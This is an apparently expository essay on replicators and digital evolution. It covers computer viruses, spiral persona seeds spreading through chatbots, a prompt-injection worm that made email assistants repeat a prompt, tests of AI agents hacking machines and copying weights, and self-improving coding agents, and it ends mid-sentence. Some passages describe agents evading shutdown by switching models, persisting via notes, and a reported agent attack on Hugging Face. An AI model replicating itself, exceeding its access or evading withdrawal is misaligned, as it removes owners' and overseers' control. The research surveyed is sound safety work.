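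Unlike BFF, neither SUBLEQ nor a modified version of it produced a replicator in billions of executions. SUBLEQ has only one instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the code if the result is not positive. The shortest replicator the researchers could write took 60 bytes in SUBLEQ and 25 in the modified version. When they added a hand-written replicator to the soup, replicators often took over quickly, so selection worked as well in SUBLEQ as in BFF once a replicator was present. The researchers suspect that the length of the shortest replicator explains much, but not all, of why none arose on its own.

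They also used a simulation of the Z80, a real microprocessor, with 16-byte programs on a grid where only neighbours interact. The first replicators copied themselves with the Z80's built-in instructions for pushing values onto the stack, which happened to begin at the far end of the partner program. Several variants usually coexisted for a while. Selection then replaced them with more robust replicators that used the Z80's built-in instructions for copying whole blocks of memory.

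## Prompts and chatbot personas that users copy

The most successful replicators in the Z80 soup used copying instructions that the chip's designers had built in. Computer viruses, which have been spreading on personal computers since the early 1980s, also rely on existing copying machinery. *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) describes a virus as a stretch of machine code, typically 200 to 4,000 bytes long, that puts copies of itself into other programs. When someone runs an infected program, the virus's code runs too.

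Spafford argued that the computer, rather than the virus, does the reproducing. Otherwise, the blueprint for a photocopier would also count as reproducing, since people could build the photocopier and use it to copy the blueprint. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, a computer virus is a scaffolded reproducer, like a retrovirus, but it lacks a retrovirus's supply of useful variation.

### Why computer viruses seldom evolve

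In the seven years after the Brain virus appeared in 1986, the number of known computer viruses grew to several thousand. Some had more than a dozen variants, a few of which differed by only two or three instructions. This history resembles evolution, but programmers made the changes, usually to get past antivirus software or to do a different kind of damage. Spafford knew of one exception, in which two strains of a Macintosh virus combined without a programmer's help, and most of the resulting viruses could not reproduce.

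Random changes rarely help ordinary machine code because it breaks so easily. According to *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011), programs for the x86 processors in most personal computers survive only a fraction of one percent of random changes. Research on artificial life suggests that evolution works best when 10% to 40% of mutations are neutral (harmless), because a lineage can then collect several of them before one proves useful. The chance of three harmless mutations in a row is 2.7% if 30% of mutations are harmless, but only about one in eight million if 0.5% are.

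Some viruses rewrite their code each time they copy themselves, but the code still does the same thing. This defeats a scanner that looks for a known sequence of bytes, but a scanner that recognises the virus's behaviour catches every version. A well-disguised copy survives longer against the first kind of scanner, so Iliopoulos and colleagues went slightly too far in concluding that such variants never differ in fitness. However, if the virus picks a new disguise at random for each copy, the offspring do not inherit the one that worked, so there is selection but no heredity, as with the coin-toss trait in the Price equation example.

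Accidental changes have occasionally produced virus variants that did better than the originals. Random corruption in a nonessential part of the CIH virus produced a version that could still copy itself but that most scanners missed. A fault in Microsoft Word created thousands of variants of macro viruses, which are written in Word's scripting language. Many of these still worked because the original virus contained an instruction to continue after an error, so Word skipped the damaged lines. A variant could spread as long as its one copying command was intact.

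Iliopoulos and colleagues thought someone could build a virus that evolves by borrowing whole working functions from other software, since these are more likely than random bytes to be harmless. As of 2011, they knew of no virus designed to change its function from one generation to the next.

### Texts that a language model repeats

A language model tolerates changes to its instructions far better than a processor does. A chatbot will usually still follow an instruction that someone has misspelled or reworded, so many small changes to a prompt are harmless.

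Spafford wrote that a virus cannot spread through pure data because the computer never executes it. This is less true of language models, which receive their instructions and the documents they work on as one stream of text and may follow an instruction in a document. In 2024 the security researchers Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi wrote a prompt that, in a test setting, led an AI email assistant to repeat the prompt in outgoing messages, where other assistants could pick it up and repeat it again.

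The models did not multiply in this demonstration. *From Text to Life* (2024), a paper on language models and artificial life, distinguishes a system that copies itself from one that makes copies of something in its output. The demonstration is an example of the second, as is the spread of slogans and jokes with the help of chatbots. The prompt supplied only its text, and the assistants read, wrote and sent the emails.

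People can also copy prompts. A prompt can spread without any trick if users like what it does and post it for others to paste into their own chatbots.

### Seeds and spiral personas

In spring 2025, many Reddit users began posting on behalf of characters that had appeared in their conversations with chatbots. The fullest description is *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Adele Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of user accounts and found personas with a similar manner and the same favourite subjects, especially spirals, recursion and their own awareness. She named them "Spiral Personas".

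Their users shared two kinds of text. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out a persona of this type in someone else's chat. A "spore" stores information about one persona so that a user can restore it in a new chat or on another company's model. When Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, about half produced such a persona.

Lopez found almost no cases of this kind before January 2025, a small number over the next few months, and a sudden rise at the beginning of April. The great majority started with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. She suspected that an update to the model on March 27 caused the rise. Another possible cause was an update on April 10 that let ChatGPT draw on a user's past chats, but it came slightly too late to explain the rise.

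Lopez calls a persona parasitic only if it harms the user, for example by reinforcing false beliefs. Some readers objected to the word, including nostalgebraist, who thought the users might just be trying to help what they took to be fellow sentient beings. *Immunodeficiency to Parasitic AI* would widen the term to any AI system that uses people merely as a means, which would include cases where nothing is copied. Harm is separate from copying, since a seed that helps its readers could spread just as well as a harmful one.

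It is also unclear what to count. In a later post, *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas argued that the replicator is the pattern of text that passes between people and models, and that the persona is more like a symptom. On this view, a persona's apparent intentions are a poor guide to what the pattern will do. A persona could profess a sincere wish for peaceful coexistence and still belong to a pattern that spreads aggressively, if such statements lead users to post more seeds.

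Nostalgebraist objected more broadly that describing Christianity as a text that replicates by infecting hosts would explain little, since Christians spread the Bible because of what they believe about it. Another commenter replied that the dynamics of copying are much the same whether or not the text's claims are true. Both points hold, because the Price equation uses only the number of copies each text leaves, regardless of why it was copied, but predicting which new text will spread requires its expected fitness. For a seed, expected fitness depends largely on what people believe and enjoy.

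### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure spread with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new carriers that each carrier produces. For a seed, a carrier could be a user who has posted it. Suppose that:

- 800 people see each post;
- 1% of them, or eight people, try the seed;
- it works for half of those, or four people;
- 30% of these four post it in turn, which gives 1.2 new carriers on average.

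R is therefore 1.2. Starting from 100 carriers, the next generation has 120, the one after that has 144, and the tenth has about 620. If the seed worked for only a third of the people who tried it, R would be 0.8, and the tenth generation would have about 11 carriers. R also tends to fall as a text spreads, because more of its readers have already seen it.

Carriers can differ widely in how many new carriers they recruit, and the average, R, doesn't show this. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured reproduction numbers between AI agents in test runs. Among agents infected early enough to have time to infect others, 43% infected none, while the top 20% accounted for 62% of the spread. Unequal spread makes a new chain more likely to die out. If 90% of carriers recruit nobody and the other 10% recruit 12 people each, R is 1.2, but a chain that starts with a single carrier still dies out about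 97% of the time.

R also depends on assumptions about the environment. *AgentWorm* (2026) projected R values of 4.2 and 2.0 for two language models by assuming that every agent has five contacts. Halving the number of contacts would halve both values.

R can be below 1 even when cases are numerous or growing, because some carriers may start without a seed. Suppose R is 0.8 and 100 users in each generation arrive at the persona on their own and post about it. The number of carriers then settles at 500 per generation, made up of 100 who start on their own and 400 recruited by the previous generation's 500. If a model update triples the independent starts, the total rises to 1,500 even though the seeds spread no better than before.

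GPT-4o had been available for almost a year when, in April 2025, cases appeared in many places soon after an update. Contagion from a few early cases would more likely have produced a gradual rise over several generations. The timing therefore suggests that the update played a large part in starting the cases, even if seeds later added to them.

### What the seed contains and what the model supplies

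A seed of 300 words takes up about 1,800 bytes. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about 140 billion bytes at two bytes per parameter, nearly 80 million times as much. The seed is the carried description, and the model's parameters are an external one. A seed also needs a user who is willing to paste it, continue the conversation and post the result.

A seed may work much like the catalogue number in the broadcast example, which selected one of many designs stored elsewhere. One commenter on Lopez's post compared seeds to prions, as Yudkowsky had done with his self-copying lever. A prion transmits very little information, because the proteins it changes could already misfold in that way. If a model already has a strong tendency to produce spiral personas, many different texts could trigger one, and differences between the texts would hardly matter.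 A spore can hold and pass on much more detail about its persona.

The same text can have different effects on different models. Lopez gave several models a message that a persona had written for AI readers in emojis and other symbols. ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read it as a call for minds free of confinement. Kimi K2 produced advice on protecting human imagination while machines help people think, and Claude Sonnet 4 denied that the message meant anything. Lopez judged the fidelity "rather poor".

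Another user reported better results with a condensed description of a persona, which reproduced the same character on GPT-4o, Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi. Models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o3, drifted away from the character. This is one person's recollection, without published transcripts, but it also suggests that the model determines how much of a persona survives copying.

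When a company replaces a model, the fitness of every seed can change at once. In the example above, R is 2.4 times the share of attempts in which the seed works. Suppose two seeds differ only in that share:

| | Works on the old model | R on the old model | Works on the new model | R on the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A | 60% | 1.44 | 20% | 0.48 |
| Seed B | 40% | 0.96 | 40% | 0.96 |

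On the old model, A gains on B by a factor of 1.5 per generation and outnumbers it by 7.6 to one after five generations. On the new model, B gains on A by a factor of two per generation and overtakes it within three generations. Selection now favours B, but B is still slowly dying out because its R is below 1. The lineage will survive only if someone finds or writes a better seed.

*Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (Smith, 2014) traced how changes in computing, competition and antivirus software led one type of malware to replace another, much as different plants succeed one another on disturbed ground. Language models change faster than most operating systems. Douglas notes that companies update or replace them within months, which may favour texts that work on many models or may just drive lineages extinct.

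OpenAI retired GPT-4o on August 7, 2025, and restored it a few days later after users campaigned for its return. Lopez saw activity decline noticeably that month, though new cases still appeared and users kept working on new seeds. The variation among seeds is partly deliberate, since users and their chatbots design and test them. A lineage that survives a change of model may therefore survive as much through someone's rewriting as through selection among existing texts.

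### Copying or independent recurrence

A seed text is a replicator, like a chain letter, because people who paste it unchanged copy its words exactly. It is less certain that personas have heredity. If a model produces much the same persona whatever the seed says, many users are eliciting the same behaviour independently, and successive personas resemble each other only because they come from the same model.

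Some of Lopez's own evidence counts against descent by copying. Users were upset to find that other people had posted what they took to be their private insights, and she inferred that the main themes had arisen independently in most cases. She offered this as a sign of what AI systems want, but it also means that most instances of these themes were not copied from earlier ones.

Other evidence comes from the comments on her post:

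- John David Pressman, who had experimented with earlier models, reported that they often wrote about recursion and their own workings. He gave a sample from Llama 2 70B that he had posted in September 2023. He had never seen them use the word "ache", which Lopez found in many personas' descriptions of their lack of continuity between chats.
- Another commenter took text from a program that generates random New Age nonsense and gave it to two models, Qwen3 and o3. Both answered in a similar mystical style, although no persona had written the text. Scrambled excerpts from two mystical books did not have this effect, so the input apparently has to be fairly coherent.

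These trials were informal, but they show that a chatbot can give mystical replies of this general kind without a seed descended from a persona. Seeds might still pass on details such as the "ache".

Similarity between models is weak evidence either way. Gizmodo reported that people using different companies' chatbots keep encountering the same themes. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) points out that these chatbots were trained on largely the same text, so their similar answers are not independent evidence. The Reddit posts may also be in the training data of models trained after the spring of 2025. The essay proposes asking models that predate the boom neutral questions about the gaps between chats. It also proposes training two otherwise identical models, one with the posts about spiral personas and one without, and comparing their answers.

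Such tests would show whether the tendency existed before the posts and whether training on them strengthens it. Inheritance through training is slow because each generation requires a new model, so it is unlikely to explain a rise over a few weeks. Testing whether personas inherit anything from their seeds would require comparing different seeds on the same model.

An experimenter could take seeds that differ in some arbitrary detail, such as a persona that signs its messages with a lantern. A script would play the user, and the experimenter would assign seeds to new chats at random, so that people's tastes could not create a resemblance. Each persona would then write a fresh seed for the next chat, forming chains like those that Knierim and colleagues used to test replicators in BFF. Suppose the results were these:

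| Feature of the new seed | When the parent seed has it | When the parent seed lacks it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions spirals | 70% | 68% | 2 points |
| Has the lantern signature | 40% | 1% | 39 points |

Spirals would be more common, but lanterns would be much more strongly inherited. How strongly a feature is inherited also determines how well selection can work on it. If half the parent seeds have a feature and leave twice as many offspring as the rest, two thirds of the new seeds have a parent with the feature, a gain of 17 percentage points. Selection then raises the feature's share among the offspring by 2% of that gain (0.3 points) for spirals and 39% (6.5 points) for lanterns.

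Arbitrary details could also reveal copying in posts that already exist. Scholars work out how medieval manuscripts descend from one another by looking for shared mistakes, since two scribes are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently. An unusual phrase or misspelling that reappears in a later post would be similar evidence of descent, and tracing many such links would give an estimate of R. Lopez's survey did not trace transmission. She had recorded 115 cases on Reddit and guessed that the total was in the thousands or tens of thousands. When a reader asked about growth, she had only an impression that the number was still increasing, but more slowly than before August.

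Douglas used the comparison with parasites to make a forecast. Patterns that rely on a long private relationship should become relatively harmless, because they depend on the user coming back. Patterns that spread through public posts or training data can do more harm and still spread, since the user only has to post the text. If selection is strong, distinct strains should appear, each suited to one route. Douglas wrote that if the personas still looked equally uniform in late 2026, this would be evidence against strong selection. Distinct strains would be harder to interpret, because people who design seeds for different audiences could produce them without selection.

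## Language-model agents that copy themselves

An AI agent can copy itself, whereas a seed spreads only if a person pastes it into a chat. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that connects the model to tools such as a command line. Both are stored as files, which the agent can copy if it has a command line. The model's weights (its parameters) account for nearly all of the agent's size.

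Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, studied whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new challenges. They called this set of abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation". They built four simple agents and tested them on 12 related tasks. The agents completed only the easiest, but the researchers warned that these results did not rule out success by agents in the near future. Researchers have since tested copying more directly, in environments they set up for the purpose.

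### Copying files, then breaking into machines

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China reported that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, could copy themselves. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* recounts that the researchers gave each model a harness and told it to replicate. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine of ten. With so few trials, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 19% to 81% for Llama and 55% to nearly 100% for Qwen.

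A copy counted as a successful replication if it worked like the original, was separate from it and kept running. The forum post *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* points out that replicating took little more than copying and running files, writing simple scripts and checking for errors. The agents faced no security measures. A follow-up by the Fudan group, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), found that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves, including some whose models had only 14 billion parameters.

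In its RepliBench tests of April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) divided self-replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a company's systems, installing them on other computers, and keeping the copies running. Black, Stickland and colleagues set 86 tasks across these areas. The models succeeded at many parts of the process, but the researchers judged that no model yet posed a credible threat of self-replication. In its *RepliBench* summary, AISI cautions that a model that succeeds at the separate parts may still fail at the whole process. If an agent had an 80% chance of success in each area, independent of the others, it would succeed in all four only 41% of the time.

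In a May 2026 test, Palisade Research told agents to break into another computer on a closed network, install a model there with a copy of their own harness and prompt, and start it running (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026).

| Model controlling the agent | Weights it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Qwen | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen | 33% |
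| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |

According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, success rates rose within 12 months from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

The highest success rate, 81%, came from Opus 4.6 installing Qwen rather than a copy of itself. The new agent had its parent's harness and prompt and could attack a further target, but only with Qwen's skill. Qwen's success rate in these tests was 33% at best, so the 81% applies only to the first step of the chain.

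The network was also easy to attack. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports comments by Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert, who noted that Palisade had planted the weaknesses deliberately. He also thought a company would probably notice 100 gigabytes crossing its network each time an agent took over a machine.

An agent's reproduction number, R, is its success rate multiplied by the number of attempts it makes before someone removes it, so the success rate alone does not determine R. For R to reach 1, an agent would need an average of about 17 attempts at a success rate of 6%, three at 33% and 1.2 at 81%. Better security lowers the success rate, and better monitoring reduces the number of attempts. Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), in *SOCK*, accordingly grade models separately on making copies and on keeping them going.

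Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype virus built by researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions. The virus runs its AI models on the graphics processors of the computers it infects, so those computers supply the computing power for further attacks.

### Anthropic's report of October 2026

Powerful processors are relatively scarce, and their owners guard them. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, examined whether agents could instead spread across cheap household devices. The two Anthropic researchers reported on October 12, 2026 that a model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In another experiment, 15 inexpensive Android TV boxes ran a model together, though slowly.

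Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps in replication but made mistakes when combining them. The full sequence required GLM-5.2 or a stronger model. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that, of the open-weight models tested (those whose weights anyone can download), only GLM-5.2 finished.

Zhou and Freeman call the tests simplified, and the Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that the tests left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon after. Even if the first prediction is right, it applies to the simplified tests, and real devices may be harder.

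They expect such a replicator to double in number over a period of days. Kimwolf, a network of more than 1.8 million hijacked Android devices mentioned by Cybernews, gives some idea of how many poorly protected devices exist. Starting from one device and doubling every three days, a replicator would reach 1.8 million in about nine weeks. If defenders cleaned a fifth of the infected devices in each three-day period, reaching that number would take about 13 weeks, and if they cleaned half, the number of infected devices would not grow at all.

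Critics object that the experiments do not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Where that model ran matters for evolution as well as security, because it affects whether the new copies have a parent.

### Many instances or a line of descent

Suppose a controlling program starts 1,000 agents from the same template. None of these agents is the parent of another. If one changes its own instructions, the change disappears when that agent stops, because the program starts the next 1,000 from the template.

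Now suppose one agent copies itself, then both copy themselves, and so on for ten rounds, giving 1,024 agents. If one of the 32 agents after the fifth round changes its instructions, and its descendants inherit the change, 32 of the final 1,024 have it. This population is almost the same size as the first, but only this one can pass on a change.

Agents often start other agents as helpers. *From Text to Life* describes agents that start "siblings" to share a task and treats this as an early form of self-replication. The siblings can form a lineage only if they can start further agents and pass on what distinguishes them. Usually they do part of a job, return the result and stop. In some of Palisade's runs, an agent delegated the copying to a sub-agent, which was also a helper rather than the next generation.

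The critics' objection to Anthropic's experiments can be put in the same terms. If a model on one computer installs models on many devices, the installed models are its products. They start a lineage only when one of them can carry out the next installation itself. To demonstrate this, an experiment would have to disconnect the original model after the first copy, and the copying would have to continue for several generations without it.

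### What a copy can inherit

Natural selection requires variation, and exact copies of a model's weights are all the same variant, even if there are a million of them and they spread quickly. Copying a model with nine billion parameters means transferring 18 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but ordinary file transfers detect and correct almost every error.

Agents that run on identical weights can still differ in other files, and some agents could alter the weights too.

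| What may differ | How a difference arises | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned weights | A person or an agent trains the model further | A descendant downloads the original weights again or switches models |
| Instructions | A person or an agent edits a text file | Another edit replaces them |
| Stored notes | An agent records what it has learned | Later agents delete them, or shorten them and leave something out |
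| Tools | A person or an agent changes the code | An update overwrites the change, or a service that the tool needs closes |

Fine-tuned weights could last as long as the lineage, but training takes far more computing power than running a model, so an agent on a TV box is unlikely to do much of it. An agent could more easily compress its weights by storing each parameter in half a byte instead of two. This would shrink the model from 18 gigabytes to 4.5 and let it fit on smaller devices, though it would probably lose some ability. The agent's descendants would inherit the smaller version.

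Whether an agent's offspring inherit changes to its weights depends on where they get the weights. Zhou and Freeman note that a replicator could carry its weights with it or download them again from a public hub. If each new agent downloads them, changes to the parent's weights don't pass to its offspring, and whoever runs the hub can alter or remove the file.

Instructions and tools can also last indefinitely, since copying a file is exact, although the same words may have a different effect on another model. Notes probably don't last as long. Suppose each generation shortens its notes, with a one in ten chance of dropping any particular item. After ten generations, only 35% of lines of descent still have it. If the item raises the number of copies by 5%, s is 1.05, F is 0.9 and sF is 0.945. This is below the error threshold, so agents without the item gradually replace those with it. Anything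 an agent never writes to a file is lost when the agent stops.

Anthropic also tested inheritance through notes. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that instances of Qwen3.5-9B read notes from earlier instances, and their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. The article compares this to Lamarck's theory of evolution, in which parents pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

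The Price equation separates such learning from selection. If every instance passes its notes to exactly one successor, the covariance between success and number of copies is zero. The entire rise of 39 percentage points then falls in the transmission term, which captures the improvement of each successor over its predecessor. If the experimenters kept only the notes of successful instances, part of the rise came from artificial selection.

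Notes could become the basis for selection if lineages had different ones and made their own copies. Suppose one lineage's notes give it an 84% success rate and another's give it 45%, and each agent makes one attempt and then stops. The first lineage gains on the second by a factor of 1.87 per generation and outnumbers it by about 23 to one after five generations, if they start equal. (Both shrink in this example, since neither has an R of 1. With three attempts each, both would grow and the ratio would be the same.)

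Digital Trends reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they left notes for one another. If every agent can read the best notes, all of them improve, but the notes give no lineage an advantage over the rest.

### Carried weights and hosted weights

An agent does not need its model's weights to copy itself. In early 2026 a post on the AI Alignment Forum, *Personality self-replicators*, drew attention to agents like those built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness. About 50 kilobytes of text files distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. The harness is free to download, and the model can run on a company's servers.

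In the post's harmless example, a user tells her agent to copy itself to a rented server. The agent rents the server with her account, installs OpenClaw, copies its personality files and starts the second agent. RepliBench had already considered such agents in 2025, under the label "API only" (an API is the connection through which a program calls a hosted model).

| | Agent that carries a model of nine billion parameters | Agent that calls a hosted model |
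|---|---|---|
| Unique or essential files to copy | 18 gigabytes | About 50 kilobytes |
| Upload time at 10 megabits per second | Four hours | A fraction of a second |
| What each copy needs | Hardware that can run the model | A small server and access to the model |
| Effect when the company updates the model | None | Every copy changes at once |
| Effect when the company withdraws the model | None | Every copy that cannot switch models stops |
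| What can vary and be inherited | Weights, instructions, notes and tools | Instructions, notes and tools |

Both agents are scaffolded reproducers, since each needs computers and software that it did not build. But an outside party also controls most of the hosted agent's inherited information, as was the case with the broadcast machines. The agent's provider can train the model to refuse to copy agents, and this training affects every descendant without anyone having to find them.

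Selection can still occur among the hosted agents' own files. If copying succeeds 60% of the time under one set of instructions and 50% under another, the first type gains on the second by a factor of 1.2 per generation. Starting from equal numbers, it leads by 6.2 to one after ten generations. If the company then releases an update that raises both rates to 90%, the first type keeps its lead, but selection no longer favours it, even though the instructions haven't changed.

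Withdrawing the model that agents run on can select for agents that can switch to another. Suppose 10,000 agents use one model, and 1% of them have instructions to switch to another company's model if their own stops responding. Withdrawing the model removes 9,900 agents and leaves the 100 that can switch. If these double every three days, they number 10,000 again in about 20 days, and withdrawing one model no longer stops them. Providers would do better to act together, or to block the agents while there are still too few for such a variant to exist.

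According to the post, switching was plausible, but at the time only the most sophisticated models could run agents for long periods. Hosting services can also close servers, and financial services can cut off payments. One project, Moltbunker, advertised a network on which agents could run copies of themselves outside anyone's control, but the post described it as probably a cryptocurrency scam.

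*Personality self-replicators* considers these agents less dangerous than models that steal their own weights but likely to appear sooner. It predicts that once they spread, they will enter "an evolutionary regime" and become better at surviving and more inclined to spread. Their text files suit evolution in some ways, because agents can combine files from several sources and many edits leave an agent working, whereas most changes to machine code break the program. For the prediction to hold, useful edits must also persist for many generations and matter more than luck, a change of model or a defender's choice of which servers to close.

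### Evidence that deployed agents evolve

An increase in the number of agents would not be enough to show evolution. OpenClaw's code had 51,000 forks (copies that other developers can modify) when the post appeared, but people had made them. Finding that later agents spread better than earlier ones would not be enough either, since a new model or a developer's edit could also cause that improvement.

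Investigators would need four kinds of evidence:

- Records of which agent made which copy, so that they could separate lineages from agents started by a common program.
- Differences in weights, instructions, notes or tools that offspring share with their parents more often than with unrelated agents on the same model.
- A change in how many descendants a lineage leaves when investigators add or remove one of those differences and hold the model and the surroundings constant.
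- The same result in repeated trials, to exclude drift.

The last two require an experiment. Researchers could take two variants from the wild, release equal numbers into a closed network and count their descendants after several generations. If the variants were equally fit, the same one would win all ten trials about 0.2% of the time. Researchers could then move the suspected line of instructions from the winner to the loser to test whether it caused the difference, much as Lenski and colleagues reversed single mutations in Avida.

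*Personality self-replicators* calls fitness "tautological", but this is true only of realised fitness. The experiment measures expected fitness, so it could show that a variant had become common by luck, for example because its first copies happened to reach unmonitored servers.

Passing this test once would show that selection acted on an inherited difference. Showing cumulative evolution would require several such changes in one lineage, each building on the last. Investigators should also record whether a person or an agent wrote each change, because selection can act on both. If people wrote all the successful changes, the new abilities came from their designs and selection only spread them.

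No public report appears to describe deployed agents that meet these conditions. O'Reilly said in May 2026 that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet released malware that copied itself with a locally run language model. Anthropic's researchers expect a future with agents on all types of hardware, some of it outside human control, but they say this prediction goes beyond their experiments.

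## AI systems that design their successors

In most tests of self-replication, agents copy files that someone else wrote. An agent that can write software can also rewrite its own code to produce a modified successor. This variation is directed, meaning that each change is an attempt at improvement, whereas mutations in living things arise whether or not they would be useful. The successor can also inherit acquired changes, such as a fix for a mistake its parent made. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when each improved system makes further improvements.

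### An archive of coding agents

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. They started with one coding agent, which had a tool for running commands and a crude editor that could only overwrite whole files. They then ran 80 rounds, each producing one new agent:

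1. A fixed rule picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into its own code, which creates the new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and in the main experiment the most promising agents go on to a total of 200.
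5. The archive keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if its score is low.

The rule in step 1 gives each agent a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + k)

Here a is the share of tasks the agent solved and k is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. In an archive of four agents, the chances might be these:

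| Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of being the next parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 55% |
| 50% | 4 | 0.10 | 11% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 29% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 5% |

The benchmark gives each agent a fitness score, but an agent's realised fitness also depends on how many children it already has. Working agents stay in the archive permanently, so selection acts only through the choice of parents.

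### Gains and controls

The main experiment used SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, and a second used Polyglot, a set of smaller tasks in several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part changed.

| Version | Best score on SWE-bench | Best score on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
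| The starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The agents' SWE-bench score rose by 30 points. When the starting agent wrote every change, the score still rose by 19 points, so at most 11 points came from agents becoming better at modifying agents, which is what makes self-improvement recursive.

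The last row is the most informative about selection. In that version, each working agent replaced its predecessor, so no lineages competed and progress had to come almost entirely from directed changes. The version gained three points on one benchmark and none on the other. Directed changes did little here unless the system could also choose among alternatives.

Choosing only the highest scorer as a parent did worse than giving every agent a chance. The line of descent that led to the best SWE-bench agent twice included an agent that scored below its parent. Similarly, the line that led to EQU in Avida included a harmful mutation. Later agents in the SWE-bench line had finer editing tools, made several attempts at each task and used a model to pick the best attempt.

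Directed changes often failed, too. Only 51% of the new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in two of the control versions. Both rates are still far better than those for random changes to ordinary machine code, which nearly always break the program.

The exact size of the gains is uncertain. On Polyglot, the best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 test tasks but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the starting agent's score hardly changed (14.0% and 14.2%). Picking the highest of many scores on a small test tends to select an agent that was partly lucky. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the controls were not repeated. A full run on SWE-bench also cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for each of two controls, so the comparison matched the number of rounds but not the budget.

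### Inherited code and an external model

An agent in this system inherits its parent's code, including its tools, prompts and ways of working. The language model that the code calls is not inherited and stays fixed throughout. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the agents' code and the archive as the part that changes and the model and test results as outside resources. The agents also cannot change the rule for choosing parents.

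The value of the inherited code depends on the model that runs it. On SWE-bench, the best agent's code raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%, but o3-mini's only from 23.0% to 33.0%. The code that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini raised two Claude models' scores on that benchmark by little more than one point each. Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements are general. The SWE-bench results support that conclusion, but the Polyglot results hardly do.

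Later systems let agents inherit more. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the code that agents can edit includes the procedure for proposing changes. The paper notes that the original system depends on agents that are better at coding also being better at modifying themselves.

That assumption can fail. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a 2026 ICLR paper, reports that agents' benchmark scores do not always match their potential for self-improvement. Its system rates an agent by its descendants' scores. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the system draws randomly from its estimate of each lineage's success rate, so lineages with few results still have a chance of being chosen.

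### Harris's tree of programs

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) studies the long-term success of lineages by modeling self-design as an endlessly branching tree. Each point is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design. Branches never lead back to earlier points, so even an exact copy of a program is a new point further along the tree.

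Two quantities drive the model. Q(n, m) is the probability that program m, if it returns a successor at all, returns program n. The program and the computer running it determine this probability mechanically, and people cannot set it. People do control f(m), the fitness of m, which is the amount of computing power they allocate to its successors. This makes it a breeder setting in which the animals, so to speak, design their own young. If y(m) is the present amount of program m, the amount of n in the next generation is

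y′(n) = sum over all m of Q(n, m) × f(m) × y(m)

For example, if m has a fitness of 3 and designs n one time in three, each unit of m adds one unit of n.

### Fisher's theorem and falling fitness

One might expect selection to raise average fitness whatever the programs design. The British geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher proved in 1930 that it does so under certain conditions. Harris derives a version of Fisher's theorem from the Price equation by using fitness itself as the trait. If copying is exact, the transmission term is zero and

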